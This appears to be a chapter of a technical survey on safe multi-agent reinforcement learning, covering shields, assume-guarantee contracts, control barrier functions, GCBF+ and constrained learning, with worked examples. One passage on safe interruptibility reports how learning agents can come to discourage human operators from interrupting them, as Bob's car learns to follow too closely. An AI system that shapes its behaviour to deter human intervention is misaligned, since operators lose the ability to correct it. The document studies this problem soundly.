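Melcer and colleagues remove the need for communication by computing a central shield and then dividing it into local ones. Searching for local shields directly may be undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Local shields can exist only if a central one does. When it does, the procedure builds the agents' lists from a single safe joint action in each situation, as described earlier.

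The local shields must satisfy two conditions. The first is that the agents' separate lists form a safe action rectangle, meaning that every combination of actions from the lists is safe. This can be very restrictive. Melcer and colleagues give the example of a rule that an even number of agents must choose a certain action. With ten agents and two actions each, half of the 1,024 joint actions are safe. But if any one agent changes its action, the even number becomes odd and the joint action becomes unsafe, so no safe rectangle contains more than one joint action.

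The second condition is that each agent can track the shield's state without seeing the others' actions. Suppose several agents each control a valve, and an open valve sometimes lets no water through. An agent that sees no flow from another valve cannot tell whether that valve is open or closed. If the shield's next state would differ between the two cases, the agents could end up tracking different states. The procedure therefore rejects any action that would make the next state ambiguous.

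When the central shield already meets both conditions, splitting it loses nothing. Otherwise, the procedure gives some agents priority. An agent with priority must leave the others a safe action, but they must adapt to anything else it does. In simulated grid worlds, including a task where agents had momentum, Melcer and colleagues report no collisions during training or evaluation with shields, compared with thousands during training without them. They also found that agents with local shields performed about as well as agents with a central one. The method has to compute the central shield first, so it cannot handle teams too large for a central shield.

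### Obligations in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues avoid the central shield by computing each agent's shield from only the variables the agent observes. Their main test is a platoon of ten cars. The front car accelerates and brakes at random, and learning agents drive the other nine. Each agent chooses once a second whether to accelerate, coast or brake. It observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. Every gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres.

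A local shield, which considers only one car and the car in front, can guarantee the safety of the rearmost car but not of the others. Any other car might be hit from behind, which it cannot control, and a collision brings both cars to a standstill. A stationary car can't get out of the way if the car in front reverses, which the model allows, or keep up if it drives off.

The solution is to compute each car's shield on the assumption that the car behind will not hit it. The rearmost car's shield needs no such assumption, and it guarantees that this car won't hit the one ahead. The program uses that guarantee to compute the next car's shield, and so on to the front. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning. The proof isn't circular, because each agent relies only on guarantees that the program has already established.

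Local shields took far less time to compute than a central one. With three cars, the central shield was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. When Brorholt and colleagues reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local ones took 3 seconds. For the full 200 metres, they computed one local shield in 6.5 seconds and reused it for all nine agents.

The guarantees also simplify learning. What happens to a car would otherwise depend on the cars both in front and behind, but the guarantees make it depend only on those in front, so the agents can learn one at a time from the front of the platoon backwards. The cars that affect each learner have already finished learning, which removes the non-stationarity. The drawback of this training order is that each agent optimises only its own result, which may not be best for the team.

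Brorholt and colleagues scored each policy by adding up all the gaps over 100 seconds, so a lower score means a tighter platoon. Shielded agents that learned one at a time scored 26,435, compared with 71,871 for shielded agents that acted at random. The best policy from MAPPO, a standard multi-agent algorithm, scored 16,854 without a shield, but it risked a crash by driving very close to the car in front. If each agent recorded its gap once a second, the average gap was about 29 metres for the shielded agents that learned one at a time and at most 19 metres under the best MAPPO policy. Many other MAPPO runs scored over 100,000, mainly because of penalties for unsafe steps.

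In Brorholt and colleagues' second test, ten chemical production units supplied one another and two consumers. The team's rule required only that the last two units never run empty, but those two could not guarantee this if the units before them ran empty. The researchers therefore required that no unit run empty. These extra obligations made local shields possible, and the program computed the shields in less than a second. However, the researchers had to write the obligations themselves, and they describe finding good ones as an art.

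### Obligations that depend on one another

An ordered proof fails when no agent can meet its obligation unless the others meet theirs. Suppose two robots hold opposite ends of a heavy tray, and each is obliged to always hold its end. If one lets go, the weight pulls the tray out of the other's grip on the next step. The pair is safe if both hold on, but an ordered proof can't show this, because whichever robot came first in the order would have to keep holding its end even if the other let go, which is impossible.

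Adalat and colleagues handle such cases by checking all the obligations at once. A contract gives each agent i one obligation φᵢ, written in temporal logic. A program certifies the contract if it meets two conditions:

1. If all the agents fulfil their obligations, the team satisfies its safety rule.
2. From the starting state, the agents can keep fulfilling them forever while choosing their actions separately.

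To check the second condition, the program turns each obligation into an automaton and combines all the automata with the model of the environment. A combined state (s, q₁, …, qₙ) records the state of the environment and the progress of every obligation. The program then applies the elimination process from the previous section, starting by removing every state where an agent has broken its obligation. The contract passes this check if the starting state remains at the end.

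For each surviving state, the program picks one safe rectangle and gives each agent its part of it, a local list of allowed actions that Adalat and colleagues call a mask. In the 0/1 example, a contract that requires agent 2 to always play 0 gives agent 1 the mask {0,1} and agent 2 the mask {0}. The contract therefore determines which agent may use action 1, which the safe set alone does not.

The soundness theorem states that if the team starts in a surviving state and every agent always chooses from its mask, all the obligations hold forever and so does the team's rule. The proof is by induction over time. The program has already checked that from any surviving state, every combination of actions the masks allow leads to another surviving state, where no obligation is broken, so the team stays in surviving states forever. The robots rely on each other's grip, but this is not circular because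 at each step each robot relies only on what the other has done so far.

This argument works because a broken safety rule always has a first moment of failure. It would not work for obligations to do something eventually, which Adalat and colleagues exclude. If two drivers at a junction each commit to entering eventually, and each relies on the other to go first, both may wait forever without either breaking the commitment at any particular step.

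### The pressure-plate task

In the Pressure Plate task from the previous section, two holders and a runner move on a 7 × 4 grid for up to 150 steps. Until the team reaches the goal, the safety rule requires that the runner can still get back whenever it is in or beyond any doorway.

Without commitments from the holders, the runner's shield has to keep the runner out of both doorways and everything beyond them. Adalat and colleagues put this restriction on the ordinary shielded learners in their comparison. Those learners could not complete the task, because the runner has to pass the doors to reach the goal.

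Under the certified contract, each holder must not leave its plate before the team reaches the goal, and the runner must follow the safety rule itself. Once a holder is on its plate, its mask allows only actions that keep it there. The runner's mask can then allow it to enter the open doorway, because every combination of permitted actions keeps the way back open. The agents do not need to message one another about their choices during the run.

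This example does not need mutual reliance. A holder can stay on its plate whatever the others do, and only the runner depends on anyone else, so an ordered proof starting with the holders would probably work too. The task shows the value of commitments, but it doesn't test the main advance over Brorholt and colleagues.

The certificate also covers only what the rule describes. To determine whether the runner can get back, the program checks for walls and closed doors but ignores teammates. If a teammate blocked a narrow passage, the runner could be trapped while the rule still counted it as safe.

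### Choosing a contract while learning

Several contracts may be safe but lead to different rewards. Adalat and colleagues therefore build a library of certified contracts before training begins. During training, an algorithm chooses which one to use for each block of episodes, usually five or ten, while the agents continue to learn. It is a bandit algorithm, which balances trying options against using the best one so far. Once it has tried every contract, it picks the one with the highest value of

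average recent return + β√(log(1 + N)/n),

where n is the number of blocks the team has spent on that contract and N is the total for all contracts. Older blocks count for less, because the return from a contract changes as the agents improve. With the paper's discount of 0.95 per block, a result from 20 blocks ago has about 36% of its original weight.

Suppose contract A has an average return of 8 and n = 15, contract B has an average return of 7.5 and n = 2, and β = 1. Their scores are about 8.4 and 8.7, so the team tries B again. Trying B may reduce the reward, but it does not risk a violation, because both contracts are certified. The algorithm is not proven to settle on the best contract, and the team can reach the best safe policy only if some contract in the library permits it.

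Adalat and colleagues tested 15 algorithms on six tasks. Eight had no shield, five had ordinary shields and two used contracts. The table gives the rule for each task, the number of contracts the program checked and certified, and whether each agent could have a shield that worked regardless of what its teammates did.

| Task | What the rule forbids | Checked | Certified | Shields without commitments? |
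|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | A gap outside its limits | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Flatland (trains) | Deadlock between trains | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | A failed attempt to load food | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Connector (routing) | Blocking a teammate's reserved route | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| RWARE (warehouse) | Blocking a robot that carries a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 | No |
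| Pressure Plate | Losing the runner's way back | 2 | 1 | No |

The three failures have similar causes. In Connector, an agent cannot force a teammate off its reserved route. In RWARE, the robot in the way and the robot with the shelf may have to make matching moves on the same step.

Local shields may still be possible in those tasks despite the failures. The shields that failed had to be safe against every action a teammate might take, whereas the method of Melcer and colleagues restricts all the agents together and always leaves at least one joint action available. Adalat and colleagues successfully ran a central shield on all three tasks, so splitting it should also have produced usable local shields, provided that each agent could observe enough. They did not include this method among the 15 algorithms, and it would have been a harder test for contracts than the worst-case shields.

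Where ordinary shields were available, contracts led to higher rewards than the shields did, approaching those of a shielded central controller. Training took about as long as with ordinary shields, not counting the time to build the library. Each result comes from only three runs of a million steps. Pressure Plate had just one certified contract, so the bandit had nothing to choose between. In the other five tasks, at most two of the contracts kept for training imposed stricter obligations than the team's own rule. The experiments are therefore better evidence for commitments than for the algorithm that selects them.

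### Where the guarantees stop

Shields depend on a model that includes everything that can happen. Including outcomes that can't happen is safe, because it only makes the shield stricter, but leaving out a possible outcome is dangerous. For example, if the pump could run on for two steps after a stop order, the shield computed above would permit a violation even though every step of its proof was correct. The methods in this section also need a finite list of states, so continuous motion has to be divided into discrete steps or handled by a different kind of filter.

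Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn a shield without a model or a safety rule, which would make shields available for many more tasks. But a learned shield may fail in situations unlike those it has learned from, so it can't offer the same guarantee for the first dangerous trial.

Team size also limits the contract method. Each agent gets a local mask, but because the agents rely on one another, the check behind the masks covers the states of the whole team. On the 28 cells of the Pressure Plate grid, three agents can be arranged in at most 28³ = 21,952 ways, and ten agents in about 300 trillion. All six tests had two or three learning agents. Brorholt and colleagues handled nine by using ordered proofs to check each agent separately, which avoids much of this computation.

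The settings also capped the search for contracts at 12,000 contracts in two tasks, 4,096 in three and 1 in Pressure Plate. In every task except RWARE, the number checked is one more than the cap, so the search probably stopped before considering every contract. The certified contracts are still safe, because the program checked each one fully, but the search may have missed a better one.

Each agent must also be able to work out its current mask, which may require extra information about the progress of its obligation.

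Finally, changing contracts only between episodes prevents other problems besides overlapping permissions. Suppose the runner is beyond the first door when the team switches to a contract that lets the holders move freely. That contract may be safe from the start of an episode, because it keeps the runner out of the doorways, but it may not be safe once the runner has passed through one. All agents must also make the switch, so they need to communicate between episodes, though not during them.

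### What agents learn when a shield overrules them

A shield changes the experience agents learn from. With pre-shielding, an agent never tries a blocked action and has no reliable estimate of its value. If someone later removes the shield, the agent may well choose that action. With post-shielding, the designer has to decide what to record when the agent proposes one action and the shield carries out another. Melcer and colleagues train the agent on both the real result of the replacement action and an artificial record in which the agent's own proposal led to the same result with a penalty.

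In a team, the joint action a shield substitutes for an unsafe one can determine what every agent learns. Suppose that in the 0/1 example, (1,0) gives both agents a reward of 10, (0,1) gives them 6 and (0,0) gives them nothing. A central shield must replace (1,1), and it gives a penalty of 1 to the agent whose action it changes. The agents have settled on (0,1) when agent 1 tries action 1, which would make the joint action (1,1).

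If the shield replaces (1,1) with (0,1), agent 1 receives 6 − 1 = 5 for proposing action 1. Action 0 earns it 6, so it goes back to action 0 and the team remains at (0,1). If the shield instead replaces (1,1) with (1,0), agent 1 receives 10 and keeps playing action 1. Agent 2 then earns 9 for proposing action 1 and 10 for proposing action 0, so it switches to action 0 and the team settles at (1,0). The two shields are equally safe and each changes only one agent's action, but the team ends up with 6 under the first and 10 under the second.

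Shields can also help learning. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues found that rewards were higher with a central shield than without one on three of four maps. They suggest that this is partly because unsafe actions can destabilise training.

Researchers studied a similar problem with human operators before they built shields for teams. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong defined a single agent as safely interruptible if interruptions by people do not change the policy it learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows why this is harder with several agents. In its example, Adam's self-driving car is in front of Bob's on a narrow road. Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. Adam can still brake, but he is now afraid to,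 even when there is snow on the road.

The paper proves that independent Q-learners are not safely interruptible in general. For example, suppose two agents earn 10 if their actions match and nothing otherwise. Agent 2 has learned to play 1, but an operator forces it to play 0 on 60% of steps. Agent 1 finds that action 0 earns 6 on average and action 1 earns 4, so it switches to 0. When the interruptions stop, the agents no longer match and earn nothing. Joint-action learners avoid this error in their value estimates because they keep a separate value for each combination of actions, but they can still be misled if they choose actions by predicting what the partner will do.

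For independent learners, the paper's remedy is to tell every agent when any agent has been interrupted and to exclude those steps from learning. In the example, agent 1's estimates would return to 10 for action 1 and 0 for action 0.

The same remedy would not work for most shields. The proof assumes that an interruption does not depend on the action the agent is about to choose, whereas a shield intervenes because of that action. In the 0/1 example, if the agents ignored every step on which the shield replaced (1,1), each would learn only from steps where action 1 succeeded. Both could end up proposing action 1 on every step, and because they would ignore all of those steps, they could not learn to stop. Also, an operator usually wants the agents to learn as if the interruptions had never happened, but a shield works better if the agents learn to stop proposing the actions it blocks.

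## How can moving agents share the duty to keep apart?

Shields need a finite list of states, but a drone's position and speed vary continuously. For moving agents, engineers often use a barrier function instead. It measures how far the agents are from a violation, and a rule limits how quickly they may approach one. The limit applies to their combined motion, so the agents need a way to divide it among themselves.

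### Limiting how fast the gap may close

Suppose two robots face each other on a line, 3 m apart, and must stay at least 2 m apart. Each can advance up to 1 m per step. If only one moves and it advances 1 m, the gap falls to 2 m, which is still allowed. If both advance 1 m, the gap falls to 1 m.

The barrier function here is the slack,

h = gap − 2,

which starts at 1 m. The robots could split it equally and advance 0.5 m each, which would take them to the minimum in one step. A barrier rule is stricter. It might require at least half the slack to remain after each step:

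h(next) ≥ ½ h(now).

The robots may then close the gap by 0.5 m in total, or 0.25 m each. If they use their full allowance every time, the gap shrinks from 3 m to 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125 m, but it never reaches 2 m. Half of a non-negative slack is also non-negative, so the slack can never become negative. A system that starts in the safe region therefore stays there, a property engineers call forward invariance.

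Keeping half the slack also leaves room for mistakes. One robot can overshoot by up to 0.5 m before the gap falls below 2 m, whereas if the robots split all the slack, any overshoot breaks the limit.

The usual form of the rule is for continuous time:

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0.

The slack may shrink no faster than α times what is left, so h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt). For the two robots, the speeds towards each other must therefore satisfy v₁ + v₂ ≤ αh. The function h is a control barrier function only if every state has an available control that meets the condition.

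A real controller recomputes its commands at intervals, and the robots keep moving in between, so a proof in continuous time does not guarantee that they stay far enough apart. If they close at the full permitted speed for δ seconds, the remaining slack is (1 − αδ)h. The half-slack rule corresponds to αδ = 0.5. With α = 4 per second and an update every half second, the robots could close by 2 m when they have only 1 m of slack.

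### Dividing the slack

The barrier condition is a coupled constraint, because it limits the sum of the two moves. If m₁ and m₂ are the distances in metres that the robots advance, the permitted pairs form a triangle, m₁ + m₂ ≤ 0.5. Giving each robot its own limit of 0.25 m selects a square inside the triangle. The square is an action rectangle, so neither robot needs to know the other's move, but it excludes half of the permitted pairs. For example, robot 1 may not advance 0.5 m even when robot 2 stands still.

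Shares of 0.4 m and 0.1 m are equally safe, since they also add up to 0.5 m. An unequal split may suit a robot with more urgent work, and is sometimes necessary. Suppose a heavy robot and a light one approach each other at 1 m/s each. The heavy one brakes at 0.5 m/s² and needs 1 m to stop, while the light one brakes at 2 m/s² and needs 0.25 m. Together they need 1.25 m, so 1.3 m of slack is enough. An equal split gives each 0.65 m, which is too little for the heavy robot, but shares of 1 m and 0.3 m are enough for both.

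This arrangement fails if one robot ignores its share. If robot 1 advances its permitted 0.25 m and robot 2 advances a full metre, the gap falls to 1.75 m, although robot 1 followed the rule. To preserve half the slack against such a partner, robot 1 would have to retreat 0.5 m. If both robots assume their partner will advance a full metre, both retreat, and the gap grows to 4 m. The slack is then 2 m, of which 1 m must remain. Each robot reserves the other 1 m for its partner, so neither advances and they stay 4 m apart permanently.

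A third robot can leave an agent with no permitted move. Suppose robot B stands between A and C, 3 m from each, and A moves 1 m towards B. B must move at least 0.5 m away from A, but its share of the gap to C allows it to move only 0.25 m in that direction. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) note in *GCBF+* that most work on multi-agent safety uses a separate barrier for each pair of agents, and that sometimes no control within the agents' physical limits satisfies all the pairwise conditions.

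### Barrier filters on real robots

*Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) is an early and influential use of barrier functions for robot teams. Its filter changes an existing controller's commands only as much as needed to enforce the barrier conditions. It covers robots with different dynamics and limited acceleration. In a distributed version, each robot estimates the unknown dynamics of its neighbours. Wang and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a mix of "cumbersome" and "agile" robots, and on four real robots of two types.

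Filters of this kind typically solve a quadratic program, which finds the permitted commands with the smallest total squared change. If both robots in the example ask to advance 1 m, the program minimises

(m₁ − 1)² + (m₂ − 1)² subject to m₁ + m₂ ≤ 0.5,

and gives each 0.25 m. If robot 1 asks for 1 m and robot 2 asks to stand still, the result is 0.75 m forward for robot 1 and 0.25 m backward for robot 2. Fixed equal shares would have allowed robot 1 only 0.25 m. A central filter thus allows more progress, but it may move a robot that wanted to stay where it was. A designer who wants to prevent that can give changes to robot 2's command a larger weight.

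The Robotarium, a laboratory where outside researchers can run their own programs on real robots, uses the same kind of filter. Its staff cannot know in advance what a visitor's program will do, so the guarantee has to hold for any program. *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (2016) shows four robots swapping places with the filter running at up to 20 updates per second. In *The Robotarium* (2016), ten robots do so at more than 30 updates per second.

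Like shields, these filters can therefore protect robots during training as well as when they use finished policies. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the robots' motion and accurate measurements. If each robot's position may be wrong by up to 0.1 m, a measured gap of 3 m could be as small as 2.8 m, which would reduce each robot's equal share from 0.25 m to 0.2 m.

*Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (Luo, Sun and Kapoor, 2019) presents a method that accounts for errors in both measurement and motion. The method converts a required probability of safety into ordinary limits on the robots' commands. It assumes only that the errors have a maximum size, and it can also give a worst-case guarantee. Luo, Sun and Kapoor tested it in simulation.

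### Learning the filter from data

Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, built a filter for agents whose dynamics nobody has modelled. It extends an earlier single-agent method called a safety layer. For each constraint cⱼ, which must stay below a limit Cⱼ, a small neural network g learns how the agents' combined action a affects the next value:

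cⱼ(next) ≈ cⱼ(now) + gⱼ(x)·a.

The approximation is linear in the action, so a quadratic program can find the nearest joint action that keeps every predicted value below its limit. The layer is centralized and needs every agent's proposed action.

Sometimes no joint action meets all the limits, for instance when two agents are already too close and moving too fast. The program then has no solution, and the filter cannot correct the agents' actions. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues therefore also tested soft limits, which the program can exceed at a penalty. If the penalty is large enough, soft limits give the same answer as hard ones whenever the hard limits can all be met. When they can't, the program finds a joint action that keeps the predicted violation small.

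In the experiments, three agents had to move to targets on a plane without colliding. Each run lasted 8,000 training episodes and was repeated with ten random seeds. Under normal conditions, both filters prevented every collision in training and in later tests. The table gives the average number of collisions per run under two harder conditions, one with random disturbances after each step and one in which the agents could start in unsafe positions.

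| Condition | No filter | Hard limits | Soft limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbances, training | 194,844 | 112,190 | 3,899 |
| Disturbances, tests | 1,500 | 678 | 41 |
| Unsafe starts, training | 174,267 | 27,210 | 3,977 |
| Unsafe starts, tests | 1,387 | 137 | 53 |

Soft limits reduced collisions in training by about 98%, but with disturbances the agents still collided about once every two episodes. The hard program had no solution at some point in 57% of episodes with disturbances and 21% of those with unsafe starts, which explains much of its poor performance. With unsafe starts, agents using the soft filter also earned a lower average training reward than agents without a filter (−136 compared with −94).

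Two details weaken the claim that the method is safe during learning. The network's training data came from agents that acted at random without a filter. The algorithm also adds exploration noise after the filter has corrected the action, so the agents do not carry out exactly the filter's output. Adding the noise before filtering would avoid this.

### States where a collision is already inevitable

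The safety layer looks only one step ahead, and Sheebaelhamd and colleagues acknowledge that agents can reach an unrecoverable state through actions that each passed the check. Suppose the two robots are 3 m apart and each can brake at 1 m/s². At 1 m/s each needs 0.5 m to stop, so together they use exactly the 1 m of slack. At 1.5 m/s each needs 1.125 m. The gap is still 3 m, but the robots will break the limit whatever they do. For robots with momentum, a valid barrier function must therefore subtract the stopping distances from the gap:

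h = gap − 2 − v₁²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂),

where b₁ and b₂ are the braking rates. This formula assumes that both robots will brake when necessary.

For complicated dynamics, nobody can write down such a formula by hand. Li and Azizan instead compute the recoverable region through reachability analysis, which works out where a system can go from each state. Their safety value, described earlier, satisfies the recursion

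V(x) = γₕ min{h(x), V(next state)},

so a program can calculate it by repeated updates instead of simulating the robots forever. The states with non-negative values form the recoverable region, which control theorists call a controlled invariant set.

As the agents take turns improving their joint safety policy, no update lowers the safety value of any state, so the identified region never shrinks. The process ends at a Nash equilibrium on safety, where no agent could make the team safer by changing its own safety policy alone. The final region may leave out some recoverable states. Outside it, the agents ignore reward and try to return.

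Each agent also has a task policy, which pursues reward inside the region. Li and Azizan prove that the sequential updates described earlier bring these policies to a generalised Nash equilibrium. This is a joint policy in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy within the shared constraint.

Such an equilibrium can divide the slack very unevenly. Suppose the two robots can stop instantly and the team earns more reward the further they advance. The first to choose takes the whole metre, and the second must stand still. Neither robot can improve the result by changing only its own move, so this is a generalised Nash equilibrium. An advance of 0.5 m each is also a generalised Nash equilibrium.

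In the exact method, every intermediate task policy keeps the team safe if the team starts inside the region identified so far. The method calculates its updates from known, deterministic dynamics, so the agents do not have to risk accidents during learning. MADAC, the neural version, learns from trials and has no such guarantee.

Li and Azizan tested MADAC on three simulated robots, each divided between two to four agents that controlled different joints. The limits covered falls, excessive speed and, for one robot, collisions with walls. Early in training on HalfCheetah, MADAC broke the speed limit heavily and had more violations than MACPO, because it quickly learned to run fast and only later to slow down. MADAC's low violation rates therefore apply to late training. Calculating the safe region before training the task policy might not help, because Li and Azizan expect the learned safety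 values to be unreliable when the task policy reaches situations that the safety policy did not.

### One barrier for a swarm of any size

A separate barrier for every pair of robots becomes hard to manage in a large swarm, and a barrier for the whole team's state has to change whenever a robot joins. Zhang and colleagues use one function that every agent applies to its own surroundings. They represent the team as a graph in which each agent has links to the agents and obstacles within its sensing radius R. The graph control barrier function (GCBF) takes this neighbourhood as its input. For every agent i, it must satisfy

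dhᵢ/dt + α(hᵢ) ≥ 0,

where the rate of change includes the motion of agent i and of all its neighbours.

When another robot comes into range, hᵢ could jump from a safe value to an unsafe one. The definition prevents this by requiring a neighbour's influence to fade smoothly to zero at distance R, so hᵢ changes continuously as neighbours come and go. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a function meets these conditions, and the region it certifies contains no collisions, it keeps a team of any size safe. They describe this as the first such result with a single barrier function.

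The condition still makes the limit on one agent's control depend on what another does, as noted in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the method. A central quadratic program can solve for all the controls at once, but it is hard to run in real time for a large swarm. GCBF+ therefore uses the central program only during training, when a neural network learns to reproduce each agent's part of the solution from that agent's local view. Afterwards, each agent uses its own network to choose its control and does not need to know its neighbours' controls.

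A second network learns the barrier. Training penalises this network when it gives a low value to a state labelled safe or a high value to one labelled unsafe, or when it breaks the barrier condition. Correcting one agent's violation also adjusts its neighbours' control policies, so the agents learn to share the duty without a designer setting the shares.

The safe labels have to exclude states where a collision is inevitable. Zhang and colleagues approximate this by running the latest policy forward for a fixed number of steps and checking that the agent stays safe throughout. The run must be long enough to reach any collision, because a program that simulates 32 steps will miss a collision at step 40 and wrongly label the state safe.

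The earlier version rewarded the network for staying close to a simple goal-seeking controller, which often conflicted with safety. The new version trains the network to match the control that satisfies the barrier condition and is closest to that controller's output, so the network can in principle meet both aims. The success rate rose from about 20% to over 95% in crowded two-dimensional environments with obstacles, and from under 10% to over 55% in environments with more complex dynamics.

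Zhang and colleagues trained GCBF+ with 8 agents and tested it with up to 1,024, and they increased the number of obstacles from 8 to as many as 128. They report that it outperformed the best hand-designed barrier method by up to 20% in teams of up to 256 agents, and leading reinforcement-learning methods by up to 40% with 1,024 agents. On real hardware, eight small Crazyflie drones swapped places. Other tests included static and moving obstacles and docking with a moving target. The large swarms were all simulated, and the hardware tests used much smaller teams.

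### What a learned barrier leaves unproven

The theorem applies to a function that meets the barrier conditions at every state. Training checks them only on samples, so a neural network can meet them at every sample and still fail in between. Suppose an engineer tests 10,000 random states and finds no failure. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 0.03%. But 1,024 drones that each update 30 times a second pass through about 30,000 local states per second, and a 0.03% rate would mean about nine failures per second. Many of these would be harmless, because breaking the barrier condition briefly does not necessarily cause a collision, but a swarm may also visit difficult states more often than a random test does.

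Larger teams can also create situations that were absent from training. With 8 agents, no agent has more than seven others in range, while a drone in a dense swarm may have more. The theorem covers such cases only if the barrier is also valid for those larger neighbourhoods. The tests with 1,024 agents suggest that the networks often generalise well, but they do not verify the theorem's assumptions.

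The smooth fading of neighbours' influence is also measured rather than exactly enforced. Zhang and colleagues plotted the weights that the network gives to neighbours and found that these approach zero near the edge of the sensing radius. The theorem also concerns continuous time, whereas training estimates the barrier's rate of change from one time step to the next. Finally, the approach assumes that the sensing radius is large enough for an agent to avoid any obstacle it detects.

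Neighbours that do not cooperate are another difficulty. Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier learned barrier for failing to distinguish controlled agents from obstacles. Agents become too cautious if they treat every neighbour as an obstacle, and they may hit obstacles that they treat as cooperative agents. GCBF+ labels agents and obstacles differently, but a malfunctioning drone would still be labelled as a cooperative agent, and its neighbours would rely on it to do its share of avoiding collisions.

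GCBF+ does not make training safe either. The barrier network needs examples of unsafe states, and the control policy is unreliable until it has been trained on them, so the early trials should run in a simulator. The tests measure how often the finished policy succeeds. A separate program could try to verify the finished network over a whole region of states, but that becomes very demanding as the number of neighbours grows.

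### Gating exploration with a minimum

Many learning methods combine safety and reward in a weighted sum, so the result is sensitive to the weight.

| Policy | Safety margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5 | 4 |
| Medium | 0.1 | 7 |
| Fast | −0.3 | 9 |

The medium policy is the best one with a non-negative margin. If the designer maximises reward + w × margin, the team chooses the medium policy only when w is between 5 and 7.5. The team chooses the unsafe fast policy when w is below that range and the slow policy when w is above it.

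The epigraph form avoids the weight by introducing a target reward z. It looks for the highest z at which some policy satisfies

min{margin, reward − z} ≥ 0.

At z = 6, the medium policy passes because its two terms are 0.1 and 1. At z = 8, no policy passes, since slow and medium earn too little and fast is unsafe. The highest target that any policy can meet is z = 7, and medium is again the one that passes.

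Def-MARL, a 2025 method from some of the researchers behind GCBF+, uses the epigraph form for multi-agent safety, with a local constraint function for each agent. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* that epigraph-form methods define a safety margin at each moment and pass the worst later margin back to earlier states. If the margins along a run are 1.0, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.6, the run counts as −0.2, whereas the average, 0.45, would hide the violation.

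Son and colleagues use the epigraph form for a different purpose. Their method, EFXplorer, encourages agents to visit unfamiliar states but tries to protect the performance the team has already achieved. The aim is to prevent the problem described earlier, in which one agent's exploration leads its teammates to abandon a good joint policy. For every joint action, EFXplorer calculates

min{task advantage, novelty surplus}.

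The task advantage is how much better the action is than what the team's previous policy would do on average. The novelty surplus is how much the agent's expected exploration reward exceeds a budget, which plays the role of z.

Suppose an action has a task advantage of −0.4 and a novelty surplus of 10. A weighted sum with a weight of 0.1 on novelty gives +0.6 and encourages the action. EFXplorer instead uses the smaller of the two values, −0.4, so it discourages the action however novel the result would be. If the task advantage is 1.5 and the surplus is 0.3, EFXplorer uses the novelty surplus to guide the update. The budget moves towards the novelty achieved in recent runs that also beat a running standard for task reward.

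EFXplorer earned higher returns than existing methods across three sets of simulated team tasks, with five random seeds for each result. In one task, two groups of four agents must swap ends of a narrow corridor that at most two agents can pass through at once. If the agents head straight for their goals, they collide and block the corridor. EFXplorer let agents make detours at the bottleneck and suppressed exploration towards walls.

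The method protects the team's return. Son and colleagues prove that performance cannot fall if the minimum is non-negative at every state and action the agents encounter, but in practice they estimate the minimum from samples and do not enforce the condition everywhere. Their bound on one source of error also grows with the number of agents. In the corridor task, a collision only reduces the reward by 1.5, so an action that causes one can still pass if it brings enough progress.

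Son and colleagues also tried the stricter rule from the safety methods, which passes the worst later value back through time, but it blocked useful exploration when applied to task performance. On a task where four agents push a heavy package, the team made no progress because the rule treated every temporary loss of reward as a serious violation. That strictness is appropriate for collisions, since later progress cannot undo a crash. Son and colleagues suggest extending the epigraph form to manage exploration and safety constraints together. One way would be to add the worst later safety margin as a third term in the minimum. This would allow a detour that temporarily lowers the team's reward, but not one that brings two robots too close together.

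## Do limits on average cost keep a team safe while it learns?

A barrier condition applies at every moment, so enforcing it takes an accurate model or a well-trained network. Enforcing a limit on average accumulated cost requires less, since the agents only have to record the cost of each run. Algorithms for constrained Markov games enforce this limit mainly by penalizing cost or by making small updates that they predict will stay within the limit.

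### A price on cost

The Lagrangian method makes the limit part of the objective. For a policy with average reward R and average cost C, and a cost limit of d, the agent maximises

R − λ(C − d),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. After each batch of runs, the algorithm adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)).

The Lagrange multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls, though never below zero, while the average cost is below the limit. The step size η controls how quickly the multiplier changes.

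Suppose a delivery robot that drives at speed v earns a reward of 10v − v²/2 and has an average cost of v, which must not exceed 4. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, its best speed is 10 − λ, so a penalty of 6 puts it exactly at the limit. The table starts from a penalty of zero and assumes that the robot adapts fully to each new penalty.

| Updates so far | Price (η = 0.5) | Cost | Price (η = 1.5) | Cost |
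|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 4.75 | 6.75 | 3.25 |

Both versions end up at a price of 6 and a cost of 4. With the smaller step, every policy along the way exceeds the limit, while the larger step makes the cost swing above and below it. Starting at a price of 8 with η = 0.5 would give costs of 2, 3 and 3.5, all within the limit, but the designer would have to know in advance that 8 is high enough. When agents learn separately, there may be no set of prices that leads to the best safe policy, as the next section explains.

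### Small updates within the limit

Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation for a single agent in 2017. Before each update, the method searches a trust region, the set of policies within a small KL divergence of the current one, for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit.

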